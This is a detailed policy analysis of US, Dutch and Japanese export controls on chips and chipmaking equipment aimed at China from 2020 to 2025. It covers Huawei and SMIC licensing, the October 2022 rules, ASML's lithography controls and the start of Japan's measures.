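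The official was probably right that SMIC needed American tools, but few of them would have been unique to 10 nm production. If SMIC ordered ten American etching machines for a 28 nm line, and the same model could also etch 7 nm chips, the machines would be useful, perhaps even essential, for 7 nm production but not "uniquely required" for it. The presumption of denial would not apply, and once the machines were in Shanghai, SMIC could decide how to use them. The word "uniquely" therefore excluded most tools that work at several nodes from the presumption of denial. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2021) added that SMIC might already have much of the technology the policy was meant to deny it.

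BIS also left SMIC out of the foreign direct product rule it had written for Huawei. Tokyo Electron and ASML could keep selling SMIC any machine that fell below the de minimis threshold, as long as their own governments allowed it. Officials said they were seeking a "uniform approach" with like-minded governments, which meant going back to persuading them. Washington did not write a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools until December 2024.

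### The licences

BIS kept granting licences to both companies' suppliers. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS licensing figures for 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, a period that covered parts of both the Trump and Biden administrations.

| Buyer | Licences approved | Approval rate | Authorised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 113 | about two-thirds | over $61 billion |
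| SMIC | 188 | about 90% | nearly $42 billion |

Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that the United States approved 113 of 169 export license applications for Huawei, or 67 percent, while Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021) puts the rate at about 70 percent.

The dollar values are the amounts BIS authorised, and suppliers may have shipped far less. The SMIC total is close to TSMC's entire 2020 revenue of about $45 billion, though SMIC is a fraction of TSMC's size. Companies tend to apply when they expect to succeed, which pushes up the approval rate. BIS objected that the numbers were "an arbitrary snapshot in time" that might mislead industry, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021).

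Even so, a two-thirds approval rate is surprisingly high for a company under a presumption of denial. The law firm Hughes Hubbard explained that BIS generally approved sales to Huawei as long as the goods did not support 5G, and correctly expected similar leniency for SMIC. In practice, the policy was to keep Huawei out of advanced telecoms while letting American companies sell it many other goods.

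The pattern continued under Biden. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* reported that in the first three months of 2022 BIS approved more than $23 billion in licences for listed Chinese companies and denied only 8 percent of applications. Michael McCaul, the committee's Republican chairman, called this "absolutely astounding". In March 2023 he was still asking BIS whether it had stopped issuing new Huawei licences, after the bureau's head told Congress that the policy was "under assessment" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy*, 2023).

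### Compulsion and persuasion compared

Imposing a rule was much faster than negotiating. American officials had spent over a year talking to the Dutch about one machine. The Huawei rule took effect four days before its official publication, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei four months later. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from advance notice and public comment, so BIS could act first and invite comments afterwards. It closed gaps that the comments revealed within five weeks of the comment deadline.

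The rule was also public, so anyone could read which technology triggered it and which transactions it covered, and companies could argue with BIS about the wording. But the quiet approach in the Dutch case had avoided an open confrontation with China, whereas TSMC had to tell investors that it was dropping a major customer to comply with the American rule.

China retaliated in January 2021 with a blocking statute that lets Chinese companies seek compensation when a multinational harms them by complying with foreign law. TSMC warned its shareholders that such measures could expose it to significant legal liability. American allies also had reasons for resentment. Dutch members of parliament had already objected to a possible lowering of the de minimis threshold, and, judging by the licence figures, Washington seemed stricter with foreign companies' sales than with those of American companies.

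The rule also gave companies a reason to remove American technology. Huawei probably bought more than $5 billion of chips a year from TSMC, and a foundry with no American machines or software could have taken that business legally. No such foundry existed in 2020. But a Chinese company building a new fab had more freedom to choose its machines than an established foundry did, and more reason to fear the next American rule. The Chinese memory maker YMTC later ran a campaign to replace its American tools.

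## The October 2022 rules: the United States acts first and alone

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration published rules that applied to all of China, not just to named companies as the measures against Huawei and SMIC had. No allied government had agreed to match the new rules. *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2022) reported that experts thought them the broadest export controls in a decade.

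### As large a lead as possible

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had announced a change of aim three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (Sullivan, 2022), he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

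The two aims lead to different rules. Suppose the best factories in the world make 5 nm chips and the United States wants to keep China two generations behind, at 10 nm. When those factories move on to 3 nm, American firms can sell China the tools for 7 nm, so China advances but stays two generations behind. If the United States instead wants the largest possible lead, it has no reason to move the limit, and the gap grows with every new generation.

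The October rules set the limit for logic chips at 16/14 nm, which was less advanced than what China could already make. SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nm. Sheehan (2022) concluded in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" Chinese chip fabrication.

Sullivan also said that technology controls imposed after the invasion of Ukraine had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could harm an adversary as well as prevent it from advancing. But the United States had imposed the controls on Russia together with its allies.

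### What consultation had produced

The Commerce Department said in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that it had "briefed and consulted with close allies and partners". The day before, officials had conceded to reporters that no ally had promised similar measures and that talks were continuing, according to a report carried by the broadcaster VOA. US officials also said that some allies wanted to act but feared Chinese retaliation, according to a newspaper article archived by News Sniffer.

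Just Security's *New US Semiconductor Export Controls Signify Dramatic Shift in Tech Relations With China* noted that no Asian ally had announced matching controls, and neither had the European Union, Britain or Canada. Taiwan said publicly that it would support enforcement of the American foreign direct product rule, but that meant helping to apply American law, which TSMC already had to obey.

BIS had first tried parts of the policy through private letters to individual companies. Letters sent earlier in 2022 to KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials effectively stopped them from shipping equipment to wholly Chinese-owned factories producing advanced logic chips (Nellis, Freifeld and Alper, 2022, *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules*). On 1 September it emerged that Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their best AI chips to China. Such letters bind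 only the companies that receive them, and the October rules extended the restrictions to everyone else.

### The limits on AI chips

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new category for high-end chips, 3A090. A chip fell into it if it met two tests. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its processing power had to satisfy:

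trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation ≥ 4,800

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying speed by bit length makes the results comparable. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, which many AI companies used at the time, met both tests. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second.

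The data-rate test makes sense because companies train large AI systems on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But a designer could avoid the control by slowing the links between chips without changing the processor, as Nvidia soon did.

BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for these chips, so a processor that TSMC made in Taiwan with American tools needed an American licence to go to any buyer in China. A Chinese company that had used American software to design a chip above the limits also needed a licence to send the design to a foreign foundry.

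A second foreign direct product rule covered chips and other parts for Chinese supercomputers. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that fits within about 1,180 cubic metres and is capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) at high precision. A third rule applied to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the supercomputer maker Sugon and the National University of Defense Technology.

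BIS wrote no such rule for chipmaking tools, so while the United States could stop foreign firms from selling advanced chips to China, it still needed its allies to stop them from selling the machines that make those chips.

### Eleven kinds of deposition tool

The new tool category, 3B090, lists 11 types of equipment. All deposit thin films, mostly of metals such as cobalt and tungsten, and none is a lithography or etching machine.

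Most of the entries concern the metal contacts and wires that connect a chip's transistors. As transistors shrink, the holes for this metal become narrower and harder to fill, and a gap in the metal can ruin the connection. One entry covers machines that can fill a hole less than 40 nm wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide, without gaps, at temperatures below 500°C. Another covers machines for depositing the metal that sets the voltage at which a transistor switches on.

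The choice of tools suited a country acting alone. According to Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of CSIS, fabs use these 11 types of tools only for advanced chips, and no foreign company made a substitute. The United States had no comparable control over lithography tools, where Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 percent of the market in 2019.

The licence requirement applied to all of China. BIS would normally refuse applications for Chinese-owned fabs. It would decide case by case on applications for fabs in China owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly countries, and it soon gave Korean and Taiwanese owners one-year waivers.

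### The control on factories

A fab also needs equipment beyond these 11 types of machine, and most of it can be used to make both older and advanced chips. BIS covered this equipment with an end-use control. A supplier needed a licence for any US-controlled item, however ordinary, if it knew that a Chinese fab would use the item to develop or make chips and that the fab made advanced chips. Advanced chips were logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, and NAND with 128 layers or more. Logic chips with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat, counted as advanced at any node.

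Suppliers that did not know what a fab made needed licences for fewer items, but they still needed them for the chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. A separate provision covered anything meant for developing or building chipmaking equipment in China, which stopped American firms from selling parts to the Chinese toolmakers that hoped to replace them.

BIS expected only about 25 additional licence applications a year under these provisions, compared with 1,600 for the chip controls. It did not explain the difference, but companies have little reason to apply for licences that BIS will normally refuse.

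### The control on people

An advanced Chinese fab could still buy foreign machines outside American jurisdiction. BIS made this harder by requiring US persons to get a licence before shipping such machines to the fab, arranging the shipment or servicing them.

The term "US person" covers American citizens, permanent residents, certain refugees, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States, according to BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022). A Japanese manager therefore needs a licence to approve a shipment to an advanced Chinese fab while visiting California, but not while in Tokyo.

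The Export Control Reform Act let BIS restrict what US persons do in support of weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence, even when no US-controlled goods are involved. The Act gave BIS no equivalent power for chipmaking, so BIS had to connect this rule to weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that chipmaking tools enable advanced chips and that advanced chips may contribute to weapons. It then informed all US persons that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction.

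Some evidence supported the connection. BIS had said in 2015 that the National University of Defense Technology used American processors in two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which BIS believed supported nuclear explosive activities. Allen and Benson add that the United States openly uses its own supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions.

But the rule went much further than this evidence. It applied to every Chinese fab beyond the thresholds, even one that made only phone processors, and BIS did not have to show that any of the fab's chips had gone to a weapons programme. CSIS calls the reasoning a "novel judgment". Allen and Benson suggest that Washington stressed the danger partly to remind the Dutch government that it could act too, since EU law lets member states control unlisted goods that may contribute to such weapons.

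The tool controls took effect on 7 October, the rule on US persons on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October. BIS did not explain the US persons rule until 28 October, so companies at first had to guess whom it covered. The explanation exempted clerical staff and limited the rule to people who authorise shipments, deliver goods or service machines. *Western Suppliers Cut Ties with Chinese Chipmakers as U.S. Curbs Bite* (Whalen 2022) cites lawyers who said that Western companies often suspend exports broadly after new American restrictions and resume some once they have worked out the rules.

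### Two SMIC factories

In 2022, SMIC made 14 nm chips in some of its fabs and 28 nm chips in others. The table shows what SMIC could buy for each type of fab after the October rules. It assumes that the Japanese tool contains too few American parts to fall under the de minimis rule.

| Tool | SMIC fab making 14 nm chips | SMIC fab making 28 nm chips |
|---|---|---|
| American tool on the 3B090 list | BIS normally refuses | BIS normally refuses |
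| American node-agnostic tool | BIS normally refuses | BIS usually decides case by case |
| Japanese node-agnostic tool | No American licence for the tool, but US persons need one to help | No American licence |

Allen and Benson use SMIC as an example and write that its 28 nm fabs may buy node-agnostic tools. The October rules allowed this, but SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, so its American suppliers still needed licences, which BIS had usually granted. An unlisted Chinese company with a 28 nm fab could buy many of the same tools without a licence.

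The new control fixed the "uniquely required" weakness in SMIC's 2020 listing. From October 2022, licensing decisions depended on what the fab made, so BIS could refuse a machine to one fab and allow the same machine to another.

This made the definition of a fab important. BIS decided to count each building as a separate fab, even when one building on a company's campus makes 14 nm chips and the building next to it makes 28 nm chips. If both production lines are in the same building, the control covers the whole building.

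Allen and Benson say the United States wanted to keep supplying older technology only to Chinese companies that "clearly give up" on advanced chips, but the building-by-building definition was more generous. SMIC could pursue 14 nm production in one building while ordering American machines for a 28 nm building next door, as long as BIS approved the licences. Moving a machine between the buildings would require another licence, but American officials would have trouble detecting the move. SMIC could also upgrade the 28 nm building later, using machines it had bought legally.

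BIS could have avoided these problems by cutting off the older fabs too, but that would have hurt many more customers. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* put China's share of chips made at 28 nm and above at 15 percent, and cited an estimate that it would reach 40 percent by 2025. Many consumer electronics use these chips, so a wider ban could have disrupted supplies around the world. American toolmakers would also have lost more sales, and the allies would have been even less likely to join.

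### The case for going first

Allen and Benson give two reasons why the United States acted before its allies agreed. The first is that long negotiations would have given Chinese companies more time to buy equipment, which they were already doing as fast as they could because they expected new controls. A joint rule on dozens of tools would have needed agreement from several governments, and could easily have taken longer than the campaign to restrict sales of a single Dutch machine.

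The second was credibility. The United States wanted to show that it would bear the same kinds of costs it asked its allies to bear. Dutch politicians had some reason to doubt this while American toolmakers kept selling to China. The Diplomat (2023) reported that, after the October rules, KLA expected to lose nearly $900 million of revenue in 2023.

In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) argued that the administration got the scope, scale and timing of the controls right, despite some flaws.

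### The case against

According to VOA, one of the officials who previewed the rules said that controls imposed by the United States alone would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", and that the United States also risked harming its own technology leadership.

The American chip industry shared this worry. In Broadband Breakfast's *Semiconductor Export Restrictions Could Harm U.S. Companies, Industry Says* (2022), Jimmy Goodrich of the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that American companies would become less competitive unless the allies adopted similar measures. American losses were supposed to impress the allies, but they could also frighten them. According to The Diplomat, the falling revenue of American firms was unlikely to reassure governments whose own companies would lose revenue next.

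A South China Morning Post article argued that the faster Washington tried to choke off China's chip industry, the harder it would be to win over allies and the more likely China was to retaliate. The United States was also giving up leverage. While China still depended on American tools, Washington could threaten to cut them off in a later crisis. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* describes the rules as a bet that weakening China now was worth more than keeping that threat. It says the controls would work in the short term but probably not in the long term, because foreign firms would have a strong commercial reason to sell China what American firms no longer could.

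Speed is a better argument than credibility for imposing the whole package before the allies joined, because a fab keeps any machine it receives before the rules take effect. But acting quickly helps only if American tools are hard to replace for long enough to get the allies to adopt similar controls. Credibility alone doesn't justify the whole package, since Washington could have shown good faith with a smaller first step.

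### How quickly could the allies have replaced American tools?

Allen and Benson estimate that China would have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but that with Dutch or Japanese help it could have been "back up and running in as little as a year or two". They do not show how they reached this figure, and their own account of the industry gives reasons to doubt it.

Chinese fabs could plausibly replace American tools with ones that Japanese companies already made, such as Tokyo Electron's deposition and etching machines. A year or two seems enough for a fab to take delivery and adjust its process, provided Tokyo Electron could expand production.

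It is much less plausible for the 11 types of tool on the 3B090 list, which Allen and Benson themselves say had no foreign substitute. They also say that Dutch and Japanese companies would have had to spend billions or tens of billions of dollars on research to compete where American firms were dominant. A monopoly in China might have justified the expense, but the companies would still have had to design the machines, test them and get them working reliably in a customer's fab. They would also have risked their governments banning the sales before they had recovered their money.

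The tool that takes longest to replace matters most, because a chip has to pass through every step. If a fab needs ten kinds of American tool, and Japanese companies can replace nine within a year but need five years for the tenth, the fab must wait five years, do without the tenth, or make do with the American ones it already has.

ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023), a think tank's critique of the controls, points out that Huawei announced a phone with a 7 nm chip made on legacy equipment less than a year after the rules. This shows that an advanced Chinese fab could keep working without a full set of new tools. The chip is weak evidence for the backfilling estimate, however, because the fab could have used machines it had bought before October 2022.

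Nobody can test the estimate directly, because the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023. On the available evidence, one or two years is a reasonable guess for the node-agnostic tools Japan already made, but too short for replacing all American equipment. The policy did not depend on the shorter figure, because even partial backfilling would have helped American toolmakers' competitors fund the research needed to replace the rest.

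## The January 2023 understanding and the Dutch rules on lithography

On Friday 27 January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials were in Washington for talks led by Jake Sullivan. By Sunday, a person familiar with the talks had told the Associated Press that both countries had agreed to join the American restrictions. None of the three governments confirmed the agreement. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, would say only that the talks had covered the "safety and security of emerging technologies", Ukraine and other matters (Durbin and Madhani 2023, *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*).

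CSIS inferred Washington's aims from the design of the October rules, and people who knew the terms of the understanding confirmed the main points. Washington wanted to stop Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from taking over the sales that American firms had lost. It also wanted to stop China from buying advanced lithography machines, which American firms did not make. The second request was harder for the Netherlands because it meant giving up sales that ASML was already making.

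In public, the Dutch government had sounded unenthusiastic. Liesje Schreinemacher, the trade minister, wrote to parliament on 1 December 2022 that the October rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff, and that her priority was to clear up the uncertainty for them (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2022). She put further details in a confidential annex and declined to discuss other governments' positions. When a newspaper reported an agreement on 12 December, members of parliament asked what the Netherlands would get in return for limiting its exports, and Schreinemacher referred them to her letter (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

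### Why nobody signed anything

Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments had not yet settled all the details. The governments also had good reason to keep quiet, since China had often used trade restrictions to punish other countries and a signing ceremony would have given it an obvious occasion to do it again. Rutte said his government was communicating "in a very limited way". ASML said it did not know what had been agreed or how it would affect the company.

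The governments probably also had a legal reason not to publish an agreement, since without one each could present its controls as a national decision. EU law lets a member state control additional goods to protect public security or human rights, but not to keep a promise to an ally. China was also challenging the American rules at the World Trade Organization. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, Chinese officials pressed the United States, Japan and the Netherlands at a meeting there in April 2023 to notify the organization of their plans.

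The disadvantage was that outsiders could not check what the Netherlands had promised. This mattered nine months later, when the United States imposed its own controls on two ASML machines that the Dutch rules had left out.

### The letter of March 2023

Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls in another letter to parliament on 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023). The letter referred to talks with "international partners" but did not mention the United States, Japan or China.

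She gave three goals for controls on chip technology: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted long-term dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The cabinet had adopted this framework in December 2020, almost two years before the American rules. The policy was therefore partly Dutch in origin, although the framework did not specify which machines to control.

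Schreinemacher said she had made the choice of technologies as precise, or "surgical", as possible. It covered those in which the Netherlands had a unique and leading position, including the most advanced immersion DUV machines. When asked that spring about more common technology, she told the Tweede Kamer that she wanted to avoid unnecessary disruption to its supply chains, but would consider further measures if exporting it turned out to threaten security.

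The Netherlands would propose the same controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Schreinemacher thought consensus unlikely because Russia could block it. She therefore turned to EU law, which offered two ways to act nationally:

- Article 4 of the EU dual-use regulation lets a government require a licence for unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.
- Article 9 lets it control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The government must notify the European Commission, and Article 10 provides a way for other member states to apply the control too.

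The Netherlands chose Article 9, which better suited a general list of machines because the government did not have to connect each sale to a weapons programme, which BIS had tried to do with its rule on US persons. A Dutch decree already allowed the minister to create a national list by ministerial order, so parliament did not need to pass the new laws ASML had expected.

The EU's role was small at this stage. Schreinemacher had lobbied the Commission and other member states for support, but doubted that many would copy the Dutch list, because few of them had such equipment. No government had used the new provision that let it adopt another member state's controls.

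China objected before the order was published. Its ambassador, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper on 20 March that the controls would have consequences and that "China won't just swallow this". In *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, Schreinemacher (2023) replied that the measures were "country-neutral" and that she was discussing them with other governments, including China's. She also reminded parliament that trade with China was worth €73 billion in 2021.

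### Where the Dutch drew the line

The Dutch government published the ministerial order in its gazette on 30 June 2023, and the order took effect on 1 September. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) requires a licence to export the listed equipment from the Netherlands to any destination outside the EU. ASML therefore needs a licence to send a listed machine to Taiwan or China, though the government may treat the two applications very differently.

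The order uses the same formula for the smallest printable feature as the Wassenaar list, with the same limit of 45 nm. But it lowers K, the factor for the rest of the printing process, from 0.35 to 0.25. For an immersion machine with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the result changes from 50 nm to:

193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

This small change to one constant puts ASML's immersion machines well inside the limit but leaves the older "dry" machines outside it. Dry machines print through air, where the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect one using 193 nm light would score just over 48 nm.

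The order requires a licence for an immersion machine only if its "dedicated chuck overlay" is also 1.50 nm or less. Overlay is the error in aligning a new pattern with one the same machine has already printed on the wafer. It matters most when a fab uses several exposures to build one layer, as it must to make 7 nm chips without EUV. On a line 14 nm wide, an error of 1.5 nm is about a tenth of the width, while an error of 2.4 nm is about a sixth. A machine with the larger error can still print the pattern, but more of the chips are likely to fail.

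Under the overlay limit, ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines needed a Dutch licence, while the older NXT:1970i and 1980i did not. The older machines were less precise, but they could still help make advanced chips.

The order also covered three kinds of deposition tool, the membranes (pellicles) that keep dust off EUV masks, and the equipment used to make pellicles. It extended to specially designed parts, software and technology. The government expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that. One licence can cover several machines, so these figures are not a forecast of machine sales.

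### Signs of a common draft

The Dutch government never linked its list to the American one, but the two have a lot in common. In October 2023 BIS added the same pellicles, pellicle-making equipment and two of the three deposition tools to its control list, often with identical technical limits. For example, both lists cover certain machines for growing silicon layers at 685°C or below. The third deposition tool, which lays down the metal that sets a transistor's switching voltage, was already one of the 11 types covered by the American rules of October 2022.

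The numbering also suggests that the governments coordinated. The Dutch order gave pellicles the code 3B001.l and pellicle-making equipment 3B001.m, and BIS used the same codes four months later. The Dutch order also numbered two of its deposition entries d.12 and d.19 but listed nothing from d.1 to d.11. The Dutch probably took their entries from a longer draft that the governments had discussed together, though none of them has published one.

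CSIS had tried to infer what the understanding contained before any of these texts appeared. The table compares its main inferences with what the Netherlands enacted.

| Subject | CSIS's inference in early 2023 | Dutch rules |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines | Probably all of them | Only the more accurate ones from September 2023, and the 1970i and 1980i from September 2024 |
| Legal basis | Article 4, on weapons of mass destruction | Article 9, on public security |
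| Licensing policy | Easier for foreign-owned fabs in China than for Chinese-owned ones | Case by case, with no published distinction by owner |
| Backfilling | A ban on replacing the tools American firms could no longer sell | One of the 11 American tool types |
| Parts and knowledge | Components, and possibly expertise | Specially designed parts, software and technology |

CSIS correctly predicted the general direction of the Dutch controls and that they would cover immersion rather than dry lithography, but it overestimated how much the Netherlands would control at first. Only one of the 11 American types matched, but this should not count heavily against the forecast, since the Dutch had little reason to list tools that no Dutch company made. CSIS had also warned that the policy for deciding license applications, which was the most important part, might never be published.

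### The United States reaches the older machines

Washington evidently knew about the gap before the Dutch order came out. The day before, Reuters reported that the US government wanted to block exports to six large Chinese chip factories, including SMIC's, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). It is unclear whether the Netherlands had refused in January to include the 1970i and 1980i or Washington asked for more later.

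American parts had reportedly made up too little of the value of ASML's EUV machine to exceed the 25 percent de minimis threshold. BIS then cut the threshold to zero for the two older immersion models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), in force from 17 November, uses the same formula as the Dutch order, with K again at 0.25. It divides immersion machines into two bands:

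- machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which the Netherlands already controlled
- machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, which it did not.

BIS abolished the threshold only for the second band, and only for machines that would help develop or make advanced chips. Suppose ASML sells a $50 million machine with $1 million of American parts to an advanced fab in China. Under the normal 25 percent rule, American law would apply only if those parts were worth more than $12.5 million. Under the new rule, it would apply however little they were worth.

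Under an exception in the rule, BIS would leave the decision to the exporting country if that country had the machine on its own control list. At the time only Japan qualified, according to Baker McKenzie, an American law firm. Japan's list, in force since July 2023, already covered this kind of machine. The American rule therefore applied in practice to ASML, and the Dutch government could end that by adding the machine to its own list.

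Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled with two licensing systems, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters story. The American rule was narrower than it first appeared. After talks with US officials, ASML said the rule affected "a limited number of advanced production facilities". A Chinese fab making only 28 nm chips could still buy a 1980i without a licence from either government, unless another American restriction applied.

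### The withdrawn licences

Sales of the newer machines continued at first under the Dutch licence requirement. ASML obtained licences to ship three of its best immersion models to Chinese customers in the last months of 2023, but warned them not to expect deliveries from January 2024 onward. Chinese fabs had about eleven months after the Washington talks to take delivery.

ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), published on 1 January, that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of an export licence for the NXT:2050i and 2100i. It said this affected "a small number of customers in China" and would not materially change its 2023 results. The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), which also cited a Bloomberg report that the government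 had acted under American pressure.

The minister could do this because the June order allows her to revoke a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy, even if the exporter has broken no condition. A Dutch licence was therefore less secure than an exporter might have assumed. This time the government cancelled permission it had already given, which it had not needed to do with the EUV machine.

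In February 2024 Geoffrey van Leeuwen, by then the trade minister, told parliament that the government had refused recent applications because it feared the machines would be used for Chinese military purposes, the South China Morning Post reported. These refusals and ASML's warning to customers suggest that Chinese buyers of the best immersion machines faced something close to a presumption of denial, although the Netherlands had not announced one and still described its policy as case by case.

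### The Hague takes the licensing back

On 6 September 2024, Reinette Klever, the next trade minister, extended the Dutch list to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) put the change into effect the next day, which left buyers no time to rush in orders.

The new Dutch band matched the American one exactly, so the exception in the American rule now applied to the Netherlands. ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to ship the 1970i and 1980i. It called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances.

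The table shows which licence ASML needed to ship each group of machines to an advanced fab in China. It excludes American restrictions on named buyers and assumes that American parts make up less than 25 percent of each machine's value.

| Period | NXT:2000i and later | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 September 2023 | None | None |
| 1 September to 16 November 2023 | Dutch | None |
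| 17 November 2023 to 6 September 2024 | Dutch | American |
| From 7 September 2024 | Dutch | Dutch |

The Dutch licence requirement for the older machines was broader than the American one it replaced, because it covers every export outside the EU, while the American rule depended on what the buyer would make. In August 2024, ASML could sell a 1980i to a Chinese fab making 28 nm chips without a licence, but in October it needed a Dutch one. The Dutch government may well grant such a licence, and *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that the measure is not an export ban.

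How much sovereignty the Netherlands recovered is debatable. It regained the power to approve or refuse each sale, and could in principle approve one that BIS would have refused. But Washington had chosen which machines to control, and the American rule would apply again if the Netherlands took those machines off its list. China's commerce ministry said the United States had coerced other countries into tightening their controls, according to the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips.

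The same amendment also brought the Dutch list closer to the American one. The 2023 order had covered one type of deposition tool only if its chemical container was designed for temperatures above 45°C. The amendment lowered that threshold to 30°C, the limit BIS had already set.

### From a Dutch list to an EU list

Klever extended the list again on 15 January 2025, six weeks after another large American rule. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), in force from 1 April, added more deposition tools, cleaning tools and software for designing DUV masks. It also covered machines that inspect wafers for defects of 21 nm or smaller and machines that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm. Fabs need overlay measurements to keep repeated exposures aligned, so these controls complement the limits on lithography machines.

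One new entry covers equipment that makes a controlled immersion machine at least 1 percent faster. For a machine that processes 200 wafers an hour, an upgrade to 202 needs a licence. Chinese fabs already owned many of these machines, and upgrading them would let the fabs make more chips without buying more machines.

Until late 2025, these were all national controls, which left a possible gap inside the EU. The Dutch order applied to exports from the Netherlands and did not restrict movements between member states. For example, whether a German chipmaker could sell a used 2000i to China would have depended on German controls, not the Dutch list.

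The EU partly closed this gap on 15 November 2025, when the Commission's first update to the common control list outside the Wassenaar Arrangement took effect. The update added immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, pellicles, and the three kinds of deposition tool from the original Dutch order. The Netherlands removed these items from its own list, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). Exporters now need a licence whichever member state the machine leaves from, but national governments still decide whether to grant it.

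The 1970i and 1980i stayed on the Dutch national list, as did the speed upgrades and the measuring equipment. The EU had thus adopted the controls that the Netherlands introduced in 2023, but not those the Dutch later took over from Washington. In 2026 Bits&Chips still described ASML's immersion exports to China as only partly restricted. The Dutch trade minister was then lobbying against the MATCH Act, an American bill that would ban those exports entirely.

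## Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment

Japan announced its controls on 31 March 2023, two months after the talks in Washington and about three weeks after the Dutch letter to parliament. Japan had to consider a whole industry, whereas the Dutch measures mainly concerned one company and one kind of machine.

The Washington Times (2023) described Japan as no longer a major chip manufacturer but still central as an exporter of chemicals, components and equipment. Japan supplies most of the world's high-end photoresist and a wide range of tools from Tokyo Electron. It also supplies Screen's cleaning machines, which fabs use repeatedly between other steps, and lithography machines from Nikon and Canon.

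The United States feared that Japanese companies would replace American and Dutch suppliers at several steps of chipmaking. A Chinese fab that lost its American etching and deposition suppliers in October 2022 could turn to Tokyo Electron, and one that lost access to ASML's machines could turn to Nikon. Canon was less of a concern for advanced chips because it didn't make immersion lithography machines.

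### A licence for every destination

Japan imposed the controls under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 lets the government require a licence to export specified goods, and Article 25 does the same for technology. A cabinet order names the broad categories, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets the technical details by ordinance. Chipmaking equipment was already one of the categories, so METI could add machines without a vote in parliament. It took public comments from 31 March, published the final ordinance on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July.

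METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023) says the purpose is to prevent military use and supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement. METI also said it had considered other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment, but did not name the countries.

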